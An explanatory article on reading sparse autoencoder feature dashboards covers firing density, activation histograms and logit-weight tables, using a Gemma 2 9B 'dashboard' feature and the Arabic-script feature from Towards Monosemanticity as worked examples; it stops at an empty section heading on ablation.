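# Reading feature dashboards: firing density, activation histograms and logit-weight tables of sparse autoencoder features

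## What a feature dashboard shows and how its numbers are computed

A feature dashboard is a one-page summary of a single feature inside a language model. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to split the model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. One SAE can yield more than a hundred thousand features, and nobody knows in advance what any of them stands for, so most people use the dashboard to find out. It shows texts on which the feature fires, how often and how strongly it fires, and which words its direction pushes up or down in the model's next prediction.

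Each of those numbers comes from a short formula. Understanding the formulas requires some background on how a language model turns text into a prediction.

### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 2 9B, the Google DeepMind model used in the main example below, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The same word can appear as different tokens depending on whether it is capitalised and whether it has a space before it, so dashboards often seem to list one word several times.

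For each token, the model looks up a vector, which in Gemma 2 9B is a list of 3,584 numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers, 42 in this model. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on one token's vector at a time. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

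After the last layer the model rescales the vector, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. The unembedding has one column $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The product of that column with the final vector is the token's logit $\ell_v$, its raw score as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{\ell_w}}$$

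Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

### The sparse autoencoder

A single neuron, one number in an MLP block, is a poor unit for finding meaning inside the model because it can respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They explain this by superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

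An SAE is an attempt to recover those combinations. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, a vector of length one, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, a number that is zero or positive. The encoder computes the activations:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

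The matrix $W_e$ has one row per feature, the vectors $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts these weights to minimize the squared error between $x$ and its reconstruction plus a constant times the sum of the activations. The second term, the sparsity penalty, pushes most activations to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer with 512 neurons, and the dictionary they study most closely has 4,096 features.

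A feature thus has two sets of weights. Its encoder row determines when it fires, and its decoder direction is what it then adds to the reconstruction. The formulas don't require the two to correspond in a way that a person would find sensible.

The training loss also has no term for the model's predictions; it compares $x$ with its reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues use this fact to test whether the model itself uses a feature, since an SAE could in principle pick up patterns that exist in the training text but play no part in the model. If a feature that fires on Arabic text also raises the scores of Arabic tokens, the loss did not produce that match, so the match is evidence that the model uses the feature. This argument applies to standard SAEs, including Gemma's. The match would be weaker evidence for the "end-to-end" dictionaries trained by Apollo Research, because their loss includes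 the model's output.

### Feature 20156 of Gemma 2 9B

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature dashboards, has a page for feature 20156 in a dictionary for the instruction-tuned (chat) version of Gemma 2 9B. The dictionary is part of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. It has 131,072 features, and its input is the residual stream just after layer 9, a vector of 3,584 numbers. Layers are numbered from 0, so ten of the model's 42 layers have added their output by that point.

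Unlike the encoder above, this one is a JumpReLU encoder, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. If the encoder computes a value below the threshold, the feature's activation is zero; otherwise, the value passes through unchanged. When a feature fires, its activation is therefore never smaller than its threshold.

Language models wrote the two labels at the top of the page. GPT-4o mini produced "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced "dashboard". Neuronpedia's documentation page *SAE Features* explains the basic procedure, in which the site shows a language model the texts on which the feature fires most strongly and asks what the feature is about. The name of the method behind the shorter label, "np_acts-logits-general", indicates that the labelling model also received the feature's output tokens. Comparing such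 a label with the output tokens is therefore not an independent check.

### Panels from the encoder: when the feature fires

The first step in making these panels is to choose a sample of text. For feature 20156, the sample is 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens in total, from the Pile, a large public text collection, with copyrighted material left out. The language model processes the whole sample, the encoder computes $f_i$ at every token, and the dashboard software records the result.

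Density is the share of those tokens on which the activation is above zero. With $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ in the sample:

$$\text{density}_i = \frac{\text{number of tokens } t \text{ with } f_i(x_t) > 0}{N}$$

The page lists a firing density of 0.003% for feature 20156, or about 94 of the 3.1 million tokens. The site rounds to three decimal places, so the real count could be anywhere from 79 to 110. A count this small would also vary somewhat in another sample of the same size.

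Whether 0.003% is rare depends on the rest of the dictionary. The dictionary's file name records an average of 121 features firing per token. Divided by 131,072 features, that gives a mean density of 0.092%, so feature 20156 fires roughly thirty times less often than the mean. (A few features that fire nearly everywhere can pull such a mean up a long way.)

A feature's firing density depends on the text used to measure it. The 0.003% figure comes from documents in the Pile, so it doesn't show how often the feature would fire in conversation, which is how people mostly use an instruction-tuned model. Density can also depend on prompt length. The SAE's configuration lists a context of 1,024 tokens, eight times as long as the dashboard's prompts, so a feature that needs a lot of preceding text may look rarer on its dashboard than it is.

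The activation histogram shows how strongly the feature fires on the tokens where it is active. The horizontal axis is the activation $f_i(x_t)$, and the height of each bar is the number of tokens whose activation falls in that range. Zeros must be excluded because a bar at zero would make the others too short to read. For feature 20156, zeros make up 99.997% of the sample, which leaves about 94 values. With fifty bars, that is an average of fewer than two tokens per bar, which is too few to justify interpreting bumps in the histogram.

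The scale of the horizontal axis is a convention, because doubling the length of a feature's decoder direction and halving its activations leaves the vectors it adds unchanged. Bricken and colleagues give every decoder direction a length of one. The sample code for Decode Research's dashboard generator, *SAEDashboard* (2024), includes a step that rescales directions of other lengths to length one and multiplies each feature's activations by the original length. With this convention, an activation of 40 means that the feature adds a vector of length 40. The typical length of residual stream vectors varies by model and layer, so 40 may be large for one dictionary and small for another.

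Example texts come from the same run of the encoder. Neuronpedia has a page for a feature that fires on the word "height", and the first four examples have activations of 43.04, 41.86, 41.15 and 41.09. One is about the height of a battle, and another includes the advice to "add some height with heels". All four are at the far right of the activation histogram, so they don't show what the feature does at an activation of 5. To address this, Anthropic's original interface also showed examples from lower ranges of activation, and Neuronpedia lets visitors type any text and see how strongly the feature fires on each token.

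People use "activation density" for the percentage and also for two different charts, the activation histogram and the density histogram. The density histogram describes a whole dictionary by counting how many features fall in each range of density, usually on a logarithmic scale. For the Gemma dictionary it would contain 131,072 counts, including one for feature 20156 near $10^{-4.5}$. That feature's activation histogram would contain about 94 counts. A spike at the left edge means many very rare features in the density histogram and many weak firings in the activation histogram. Bricken and colleagues used densities across the dictionary as a guide during training, to see how many features were still alive and on what share of tokens they fired. The density histogram is a tool for judging an SAE, and it appears on a single feature's dashboard only as background, if at all.

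### Panels from the decoder: what the feature writes

The rest of the dashboard needs no text sample. It comes from multiplying two sets of weights that stay fixed once training is over. For an SAE on the residual stream, the logit weight of feature $i$ for token $v$ is

$$w_{i,v} = d_i \cdot u_v$$

the product of the feature's decoder direction with the token's column of the unembedding. Doing this for every token in Gemma's vocabulary gives about 256,000 numbers per feature. The logit table prints the ten highest and the ten lowest. Neuronpedia's table for feature 20156 looks like this, with ␣ for a leading space:

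| Highest | Logit weight | Lowest | Logit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ␣Dashboard | 2.17 | ␣wymien | −0.36 |
| Dashboard | 2.16 | Jews | −0.35 |
| dashboard | 2.08 | ␣EconPapers | −0.35 |
| ␣dashboard | 2.02 | wine | −0.32 |
| ␣dashboards | 1.60 | ␣păr | −0.29 |
| ashboard | 1.35 | ␣Juifs | −0.29 |
| ␣DASH | 1.23 | Bitter | −0.28 |
| ␣Dash | 1.20 | ␣bite | −0.28 |
| DASH | 1.15 | ␣latach | −0.28 |
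| Dash | 1.12 | /* | −0.28 |

The left side is easy to interpret because every entry is a form or fragment of one word. The largest positive weight is also six times the magnitude of the most negative one. The right side looks like noise. It contains "Jews" and its French equivalent, but words with related meanings tend to have similar columns in the unembedding, so when one gets a low weight by chance, the other often does too.

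The size of the logit weights alone does not show whether the positive or negative list is meaningful. On Neuronpedia's page for the "height" feature, "heights" has the highest weight, 0.91, followed by "height", "stature" and "cliffs". The fragment "utical" has the lowest, −0.94, and the rest of the negative list is a miscellaneous mix. Entry for entry, the weights in the two lists are almost the same size, but only the positive list has a theme.

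The formula is part of the reason. A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle between them. Decoder directions have length one, but unembedding columns vary in length, so a token with a long column can reach either end of the table with only a slight alignment. Tokens that the model never has to predict can also appear there. For one feature at layer 10 of Gemma 2B, an earlier and smaller model, Neuronpedia lists the marker that opens every text as the most suppressed token, at −2.26, twice the size of the next entry. No text continues with that marker, so the number does little to explain the feature. Bricken and colleagues leave out extremely rare and unused tokens when they plot logit weights.

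Their own formula is longer than the one above, because their SAE works on the neurons inside the MLP block and its directions first have to pass into the residual stream:

$$w_i = d_i\, W_{down}\, \pi\, L\, W_{unembed}$$

$W_{down}$ is the MLP's output matrix. The next two factors approximate the final normalisation, with $\pi$ removing the vector's mean and $L$ rescaling its coordinates. The result is a row of logit weights, one for each token. Bricken and colleagues then shift each feature's weights so that their median is zero. This is valid because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. A token with a logit weight of zero is therefore at the feature's median, and "suppressed" means suppressed relative to that median.

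The logit-weight histogram shows the whole row, counting each token in the vocabulary once. It looks like the activation histogram and often sits close to it, but the activation histogram counts positions in a text instead of vocabulary tokens. The table shows only 20 of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, and the logit-weight histogram is the only panel that shows anything about the rest.

A feature's direct effect on a token's score is its logit weight for that token multiplied by its activation. If feature 20156 fired at 10, it would add 21.7 to the score of "␣Dashboard" and subtract 3.6 from that of "␣wymien", before the final normalisation scales both. This calculation assumes that the feature's vector reaches the unembedding unchanged. In a one-layer model, the direct effect is nearly all of the feature's effect. At layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, another 32 layers process the vector first, and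 deeper models have features whose logit tables show no readable pattern. Even a table as clear as this one doesn't show whether the feature promotes "dashboard" because the word is about to come or carries a trace of it because the word has just appeared.

Some pages also compare the feature with individual neurons. The "neuron alignment" panel lists the largest coordinates of the decoder direction, each with its share of the sum of the absolute values of all coordinates. For the Gemma 2B feature, Neuronpedia lists the largest coordinate's share as 1.0%, so the direction is spread over many coordinates and no single one could represent the feature on its own. The "correlated neurons" panel beside it is computed from activations over text, so it belongs with the encoder's panels.

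Unlike everything described so far, ablation changes the model's computation. The software sets the feature's activation to zero, runs the rest of the model and compares the new predictions with the original ones. In the example texts, Anthropic's interface underlines a token in blue if the feature helped the model predict it and in red if the feature made it less likely.

### Where the dashboards come from

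The layout dates from October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published a browsable interface with their paper. For each feature in 90 dictionaries, the interface shows example texts, logit effects and ablations. A second view shows every feature active on a given text.

Researchers outside Anthropic first had to rebuild the interface. In *SAE Visualizer*, McDougall (2024) released sae_vis, an open-source library that replicates it and also lets the reader start from either a feature or a prompt. In a later version, hovering over a token shows how ablation changes the correct token's probability. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied to McDougall's announcement, *SAE-VIS*, that the library had saved them the effort of writing their own. McDougall no longer actively maintains sae_vis and points users to SAELens, a larger library that relies on a fork of his code. The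 fork, *SAEDashboard*, can produce dashboards in bulk and in the format that Neuronpedia uses. It also handles cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that work across several layers at once.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia with support from Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and others. As of 2026, the site offers a search over more than 50 million features and other vectors, from models as old as GPT-2 small and as recent as Gemma 4 31B. It also has newer tools, including one that traces a model's internal steps on a given prompt and one that translates internal activity into sentences. For its feature pages, Neuronpedia lists top activations, top logits, activation density and live testing on new text. The list omits ablation, the only part of the 2023 interface that measured how removing a feature changes the model's predictions.

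## An Arabic script feature: what the activation histogram shows

An activation histogram shows how strongly a feature fires but not on what text. The dashboard shows example texts beside it, but has room for only a few. For some features, Bricken and colleagues checked a large sample of firings at once by writing a program that scores any token by how typical it is of one kind of text. They then coloured the histogram's bars by that score.

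The main example in *Towards Monosemanticity* is feature A/1/3450, which fires on text in Arabic script, including Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. The label means feature 3450 in dictionary 1 for model A, the paper's one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this feature because it is easy to analyse. A program can recognise Arabic letters, but it would be much harder to write one that recognises text about fantasy games, their example of a feature with no simple test.

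### A score for Arabic script

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, groups the characters of each script into blocks. This makes it possible to estimate how likely a string $s$ is in Arabic-script text and to compare that with how likely it is in the dataset as a whole:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

A string that is equally common in Arabic text and in the dataset overall scores zero, and an English word gets a strongly negative score. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a string that occurs only in Arabic text is about 770 times as common there as in the dataset overall. With exact probabilities and natural logarithms, it would score about 6.6. Bricken and colleagues call the score a proxy because it is used in place of a person's judgment of the text.

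According to the proxy, 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires are in Arabic script. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where the activation is above 5.

Even among the feature's weakest activations, 25% are on Arabic text. That is roughly 190 times the base rate, since only about one firing in 770 would be on Arabic text if the feature fired at random. Overall, 81% of firings are on Arabic text, so at most about a quarter of all firings can be as mixed as the weakest ones, even if all the others are on Arabic text.

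### Why weak activations are harder to interpret

The proxy is part of the problem because it gives low scores to spaces, line breaks and most punctuation marks, which belong to other Unicode blocks, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. A Hebrew feature in the same dictionary, A/1/416, has some low-scoring tokens even among its strong activations, and many of these appear to be whitespace or punctuation. The true share of Arabic text at the weak end is therefore probably above 25%. But proxy errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop from 98%, and there are at least three other explanations.

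The SAE may have learned a direction that is slightly off. Suppose the feature's encoder row points 10 degrees away from the ideal direction for Arabic script, towards the direction for some unrelated kind of text. If Arabic script is present at a strength of 10, the encoder computes $10 \cos 10° \approx 9.8$, which is close to the true strength. For the unrelated text at the same strength, it computes $10 \sin 10° \approx 1.7$, so the feature activates weakly on that text unless the encoder's offset cancels this value. A small error in the direction can therefore add unrelated text to the left side of the histogram without affecting the right side. Bricken and colleagues suggest this as a reason why features in general become less consistent at low activations.

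Other features also add noise. The dictionary has 4,096 directions in a space of 512 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$, positive or negative. If ten other features are active at a strength of 5, their combined contribution to this feature's encoder is typically around $0.044 \times 5 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.7$. That is small beside an activation of 8 but could account for an activation of 0.5. Real directions aren't random, so this is only a rough estimate. A dictionary that is too small makes the problem worse, because a feature it lacks can appear as weak activations spread over several features it has.

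The last explanation is uncertainty in the model. Arabic characters often take up two tokens, each a fragment of the character's code, and a one-layer model has limited ability to infer what a fragment belongs to. If activation tracks the model's confidence, weak activations should fall on Arabic text only some of the time. A share of 25% would then accurately reflect the model's uncertainty and would not indicate a fault in the dictionary.

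The histogram alone can't separate these explanations, but a comparison with a second model helps. Bricken and colleagues trained another one-layer model on the same data from a different random starting point, then trained a separate dictionary for it. The closest match to A/1/3450 in that dictionary is B/1/1334. Their activations correlate at 0.91, but B/1/1334 is more specific to Arabic script at activations between 0 and 1. The same proxy is used for both features, so its errors can't explain the difference. At least some of the weak, non-Arabic firings of A/1/3450 must come from its particular model or dictionary.

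### Activation level and interpretability in other features

Bricken and colleagues hand-picked the Arabic feature, so they also looked at randomly sampled features. They divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum activation into 11 evenly spaced intervals and drew examples uniformly from them. One of them then rated how well the examples in each interval fitted a hypothesis about the whole feature, without knowing whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron. He rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. They sampled the whole range because many neurons seem to have a single meaning in their top examples but turn out to have several at lower activations.

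The hypotheses fitted the features' higher activation intervals better than the lower ones. Many features were consistent over the whole range, while others were consistent over the top 60% and quickly became less interpretable below that. The sample is small, and the ratings depend on one person's judgment. Most of a feature's activations also tend to fall in the lowest intervals, so evenly spaced intervals give weak activations less weight than their share of the total.

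The same pattern appeared in a much larger model the following year. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. These features were too abstract for a proxy based on characters, so the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features with straightforward interpretations. The ratings ranged from 0, for a feature irrelevant to the text, to 3, for one that cleanly identifies the highlighted words.

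The ratings were high for strong activations and lower for weaker ones. Some of the weak firings still made sense. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transport infrastructure fires strongly on trains, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use. Such firings count as errors under a proxy or rating scale built around a narrow label, although the label may be too narrow. Templeton and colleagues list this as one possible explanation for weak firings, alongside the model's confidence, flaws in the dictionary and interference between features. Their experiment doesn't determine how much each contributes.

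### Weighting each bar by activation

An ordinary histogram counts an activation of 0.5 and an activation of 8 as one token each. The expected value plot, which Bricken and colleagues take from earlier work by Cammarata and colleagues, multiplies the number of tokens in each bar by their activation. Each bar's height then shows how much of the feature's total activation comes from that range of activations.

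Take an invented Arabic feature that fires on 100 tokens, most of them weakly:

| Activation | Tokens | Of which Arabic | Tokens × activation | Of which Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 15 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 60 | 48 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 100 | 51 | 250 | 215.5 |

In the ordinary histogram, the bar for the weakest activations is the tallest, with 60% of the tokens. Only 51% of all firings are on Arabic text, so the feature looks poor by this measure. When each token is weighted by its activation, that bar holds 12% of the total, and 86% of the activation comes from Arabic text. Most of the activation of the real feature A/1/3450 also comes from Arabic script.

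The weighting makes sense in a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the logits grows roughly in proportion to its activation, and its effect on a token's odds grows even faster. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues acknowledge there is no conclusive argument that larger activations have larger effects, but they expect this to be true in general.

The unweighted count is still the right one for some purposes, such as using the invented feature as an alarm for Arabic text. If the alarm goes off at every activation above zero, 49 of its 100 alarms are false. Most of the activations behind those false alarms are small, but each still sets off the alarm. Raising the threshold to 5 removes all the false alarms, but also 31 of the 51 correct ones.

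### Specificity and sensitivity

All of these percentages measure specificity, the share of a feature's firings that are on the right kind of text. (Statisticians usually call this precision and use "specificity" for something else.) Sensitivity is the share of the right kind of text on which the feature fires. The histogram leaves out zeros, so it doesn't show any Arabic text on which the feature doesn't fire.

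Working out the sensitivity requires two more numbers, the feature's density and the base rate of the text:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{specificity} \times \text{density}}{\text{base rate}}$$

With a specificity of 81% and a base rate of 0.13%, a density of 0.16% would mean the feature fires on practically all Arabic text, while a density of 0.08% would mean it fires on half. The coloured bars could have the same proportions in both cases. A dashboard lists the density but rarely gives a way to find a concept's base rate.

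Feature A/1/3450 misses some Arabic text. In a random set of examples, it fails to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another feature, A/1/3134, fires in exactly those places. When a character takes up two tokens, A/1/3450 fires only on the last one, and A/1/3399 fires on the first. Searching a corpus for Arabic with A/1/3450 alone would therefore miss these tokens, even though other features in the dictionary cover them.

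Bricken and colleagues captured specificity and sensitivity in one number by calculating the Pearson correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy over 40 million tokens. The correlation for the Arabic feature is 0.74, where 1 would mean that the activation and the proxy rise and fall together perfectly. If both were yes-or-no signals for a rare kind of text, the correlation would be close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so a low value of either would reduce it. This is only a rough guide to the real figures because activations vary in strength.

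The correlation also falls if the proxy is wrong. The DNA feature, A/1/2937, fires on sequences such as "CCTGGTACTG" and has a correlation of 0.8 with a proxy that looks for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Strings such as "CAT" also occur in ordinary text, so the proxy considers at least two tokens at a time. In a set of examples where the two disagreed, all but two of the cases where only the feature fired were DNA. The proxy misses "TGG AGT", for instance, because of the space. The feature also fires on the characters just before the sequence in "5'-TCT", and removing it there worsens the model's predictions of the letters that follow. In the cases where only the proxy detected DNA, the feature began to fire one token later. On this evidence, the feature detects DNA better than the proxy does.

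The base64 feature, A/1/2357, has a correlation of 0.38 with its proxy. Base64 encodes binary data as text using letters, digits and two symbols, and it often looks like a long random string in a web address. The histogram shows that the feature is quite specific to such strings. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low correlation mostly to the proxy being too broad, since it also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F and have their own feature, A/1/3817. Under the yes-or-no approximation, a perfectly specific feature that fired on only one in seven of the tokens accepted by the proxy would have a correlation of 0.38. The feature also has gaps, since it doesn't fire on some single digits inside base64 strings, where another feature fires. The correlation alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from those gaps and how much from the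 proxy.

A feature can fail to fire on some matching tokens even when the proxy has no such ambiguity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) includes a histogram for a feature that fires mostly on apostrophes, especially at high activations. Apostrophes are easy to identify, yet the feature doesn't fire on all of them.

Sensitivity is harder to measure for more abstract features because someone has to find or write text that should make the feature fire. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every version they tried. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares all the features active on different versions of a text. When the language changed but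 the script stayed the same, the average overlap was 0.50, measured as the number of features active on both versions divided by the number active on either. Overlap between whole sets doesn't show whether any particular feature kept firing.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested each feature by collecting 15 texts on which it fires and asking GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. They did not give the model a description of the feature, since a vague description would lead to unsuitable texts. A feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

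They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The dashboards for these features would look convincing. Density and sensitivity were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

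Poor imitation is unlikely to explain most of the cases in which a generated text failed to activate a feature. Human raters, who didn't know the origin of each text, judged 79% of these texts to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts on which the feature does fire. The results leave out many features, because Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when they shortened its examples. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features initially sampled remained.

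They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger. One known cause is feature absorption, described by Chanin and colleagues, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one does. A feature for mathematics might not fire on algebra because an algebra feature fires there. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since it is lower for one active feature than for two. The gap at "al-" in the Arabic feature looks similar, although Bricken and colleagues didn't test whether it has the same cause.

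### How the encoder shapes the histogram

Two dictionaries can give differently shaped histograms for the same concept because the rule that turns encoder values into activations especially affects the weak end of the histogram.

The Arabic feature comes from a dictionary with a ReLU encoder and a penalty on the sum of the activations, known as an L1 penalty. This penalty makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature accounts for a vector of length $a$ along its direction. Training then favours the activation $f$ that minimises

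$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Every activation loses the same amount, so weak ones lose proportionally more. Templeton and colleagues used a penalty of 5, which in this simplified case would take 2.5 off each activation. A true strength of 20 would appear as 17.5, and a true strength of 3 would appear as 0.5. In a real SAE, many features are active together and the encoder can only approximate these values. Still, a bar near zero may contain tokens on which the concept was moderately strong.

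A JumpReLU encoder, like the one behind feature 20156 of Gemma 2 9B, leaves a gap in the histogram between zero and the feature's threshold. JumpReLU dictionaries are usually trained with a penalty on the number of active features. This penalty is the same for an activation of 5 as for one of 50, so it doesn't shrink activations the way an L1 penalty does.

The missing stretch of weak activations can make a feature look more specific than it would with a ReLU encoder, because the weakest activations are also the most mixed. Templeton and colleagues found that rounding small activations to zero could improve specificity without much worse reconstruction, which suggests that many of them carry little information. But a threshold removes correct firings along with false ones, so a clean left edge isn't evidence of high sensitivity. The features that Tian and colleagues tested came from JumpReLU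 dictionaries.

A TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so whether a feature fires depends on the other features' values rather than on a fixed threshold. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the encoder computes a value of 3 for the Arabic feature. If three other features have values of 9, 7 and 4, the Arabic feature's activation is zero. On another token, where the others' highest values are 9, 2 and 1, the same value of 3 is kept. The histogram would include only the second token, although the evidence for Arabic script was equally strong on both. The low end of the histogram therefore depends partly on how many other features had high values on the same tokens, which a dashboard for a single feature doesn't show.

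## Arabic script and PLOS ONE features: logit weights in a one-layer model

A logit table is easiest to check in a one-layer model, where no later layer can alter what a feature adds. The Arabic script feature A/1/3450 comes from such a model, and experiments on the feature confirm what its highest logit weights suggest. But even there, some features have large logit weights that mean nothing.

### From the feature to the logits

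The model has one attention block followed by one MLP block. The 512 neurons of the MLP produce the vector $x$, the matrix $W_{down}$ converts it into 128 numbers, and the model adds these to the residual stream. Replacing $x$ with the SAE's sum of features gives the final residual stream vector:

$$r = r_0 + \sum_i f_i\, d_i W_{down}$$

Each feature adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. The term $r_0$ contains everything else, including the token's embedding, the output of the attention block and the part of $x$ that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

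Only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the 128 numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(r)$ and rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the matrix $\pi$ reproduces it exactly. Because $\sigma(r)$ depends on the whole vector and changes from token to token, the division is nonlinear, and Bricken and colleagues replace it with a fixed diagonal matrix $L$. This gives the product from the first section, $w_i = d_i\, W_{down}\, \pi\, L\, W_{unembed}$, in which only $L$ is approximate.

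The zero point of these weights is arbitrary. Suppose a model has four tokens and a feature's logit weights for them are 3, 1, 1 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 0, 0 and 0, and subtracting 3 gives 0, −2, −2 and −2. All three lists have the same effect on the probabilities, so "promotes the first token" and "suppresses the other three" describe the same feature. Setting the median to zero gives the second list. This is sensible for a feature that affects few tokens, because it puts the unaffected majority at zero. Without this shift, most of the vocabulary may lie above or below zero, so a minus sign alone doesn't show that the feature makes a token less likely.

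A token with a positive weight can also lose probability. Adding the feature changes the log-probability of token $v$ by

$$\Delta \log p_v = f_i\, w_{i,v} - \log \sum_{u} p_u\, e^{f_i w_{i,u}}$$

where $p_u$ is the probability of token $u$ without the feature. The second term is the same for every token, and it is large if the feature strongly promotes something that was already likely. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and a feature adds 3 to one logit and 0.5 to the other, the second token falls to about 8%.

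### What a logit weight of 1.1 means

A logit weight is a change in logit per unit of activation. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so the feature multiplies the odds of token $a$ against token $b$ by

$$e^{f_i (w_{i,a} - w_{i,b})}$$

The effect on the logit is proportional to the activation, so the effect on the odds is exponential. A weight of 1.1 triples a token's odds at an activation of 1 and multiplies them by $3^5 = 243$ at an activation of 5. The table below assumes that the feature has a weight of 1.1 for one token and zero for all others.

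| Activation | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 0.1% | Probability, starting from one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.17% | 0.00000017% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.0000003% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9% | 0.0000009% |
| 5 | 243 | 20% | 0.000024% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 87% | 0.00066% |

The same weight can therefore determine the prediction or make no practical difference, depending on how likely the token was without the feature. A logit table doesn't include that probability.

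The final normalisation is another reason not to treat the values in a table as log-odds. If $\sigma(r)$ for a token is twice the value built into $L$, the feature's contribution to every logit is halved, and a factor of 243 shrinks to about 16. The feature's own vector is also part of $r$, so a very strong activation increases $\sigma(r)$ and partly offsets its own effect on the logits. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the same caveat for the logit effects of attention heads, which hold only up to a scaling factor from the last layer norm.

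This error affects the size of the weights much more than their order. Layer normalisation divides the whole vector by a single number, so it scales all of a feature's logit weights together. Neuronpedia's formula, $d_i \cdot u_v$, omits this division. In the Gemma example, the 2.17 for "␣Dashboard" can be compared with the 1.60 for "␣dashboards", but it doesn't mean that one unit of activation multiplies the odds by $e^{2.17}$.

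### The Arabic feature's logit weights

The logit-weight histogram for A/1/3450 has a large peak at zero, which contains most of the vocabulary, and a much smaller one at the far right. The tokens in the small peak are Arabic characters and fragments of them. Two of the fragments are the hexadecimal bytes D8 and D9, one of which is the first byte of most characters in the basic Arabic block. For example, the letter ث consists of the bytes D8 and AB.

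These fragments also fit where A/1/3450 fires, which is on the second token of a split character. In Arabic text, the next token is often the first byte of another character. Two features work similarly for Hebrew. A/1/416 promotes D7, the first byte of most Hebrew characters, and A/1/1016 fires on D7 and promotes the bytes that can complete the character.

The gap between the peaks depends on the kind of text. A token either belongs to Arabic script or doesn't, but almost any string of Latin letters could appear in base64, so the base64 feature's histogram has a gradual transition between the promoted tokens and the rest. Bricken and colleagues give the example of "fr", a plausible piece of base64 that is also a common abbreviation for French. The model may already give such a token a fair probability for other reasons, so it could be a mistake for the base64 feature to promote it strongly.

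Logit weights can also separate features that fire on similar text. Feature A/1/2364 fires on digits inside base64 strings and promotes nearly the same tokens as the main base64 feature, except that its weights for digits are much lower. This is because the tokeniser merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. In the smallest dictionary, feature A/0/341 fires on "the" in mathematical text and promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A feature in a larger dictionary fires on "the" in text about machine learning and promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

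Individual neurons are harder to read in this way. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the Arabic feature, A/neurons/489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The tokens with its highest logit weights include Russian and Korean ones. Its weights for Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on the whole, and some are negative.

### Checking the weights by ablation and pinning

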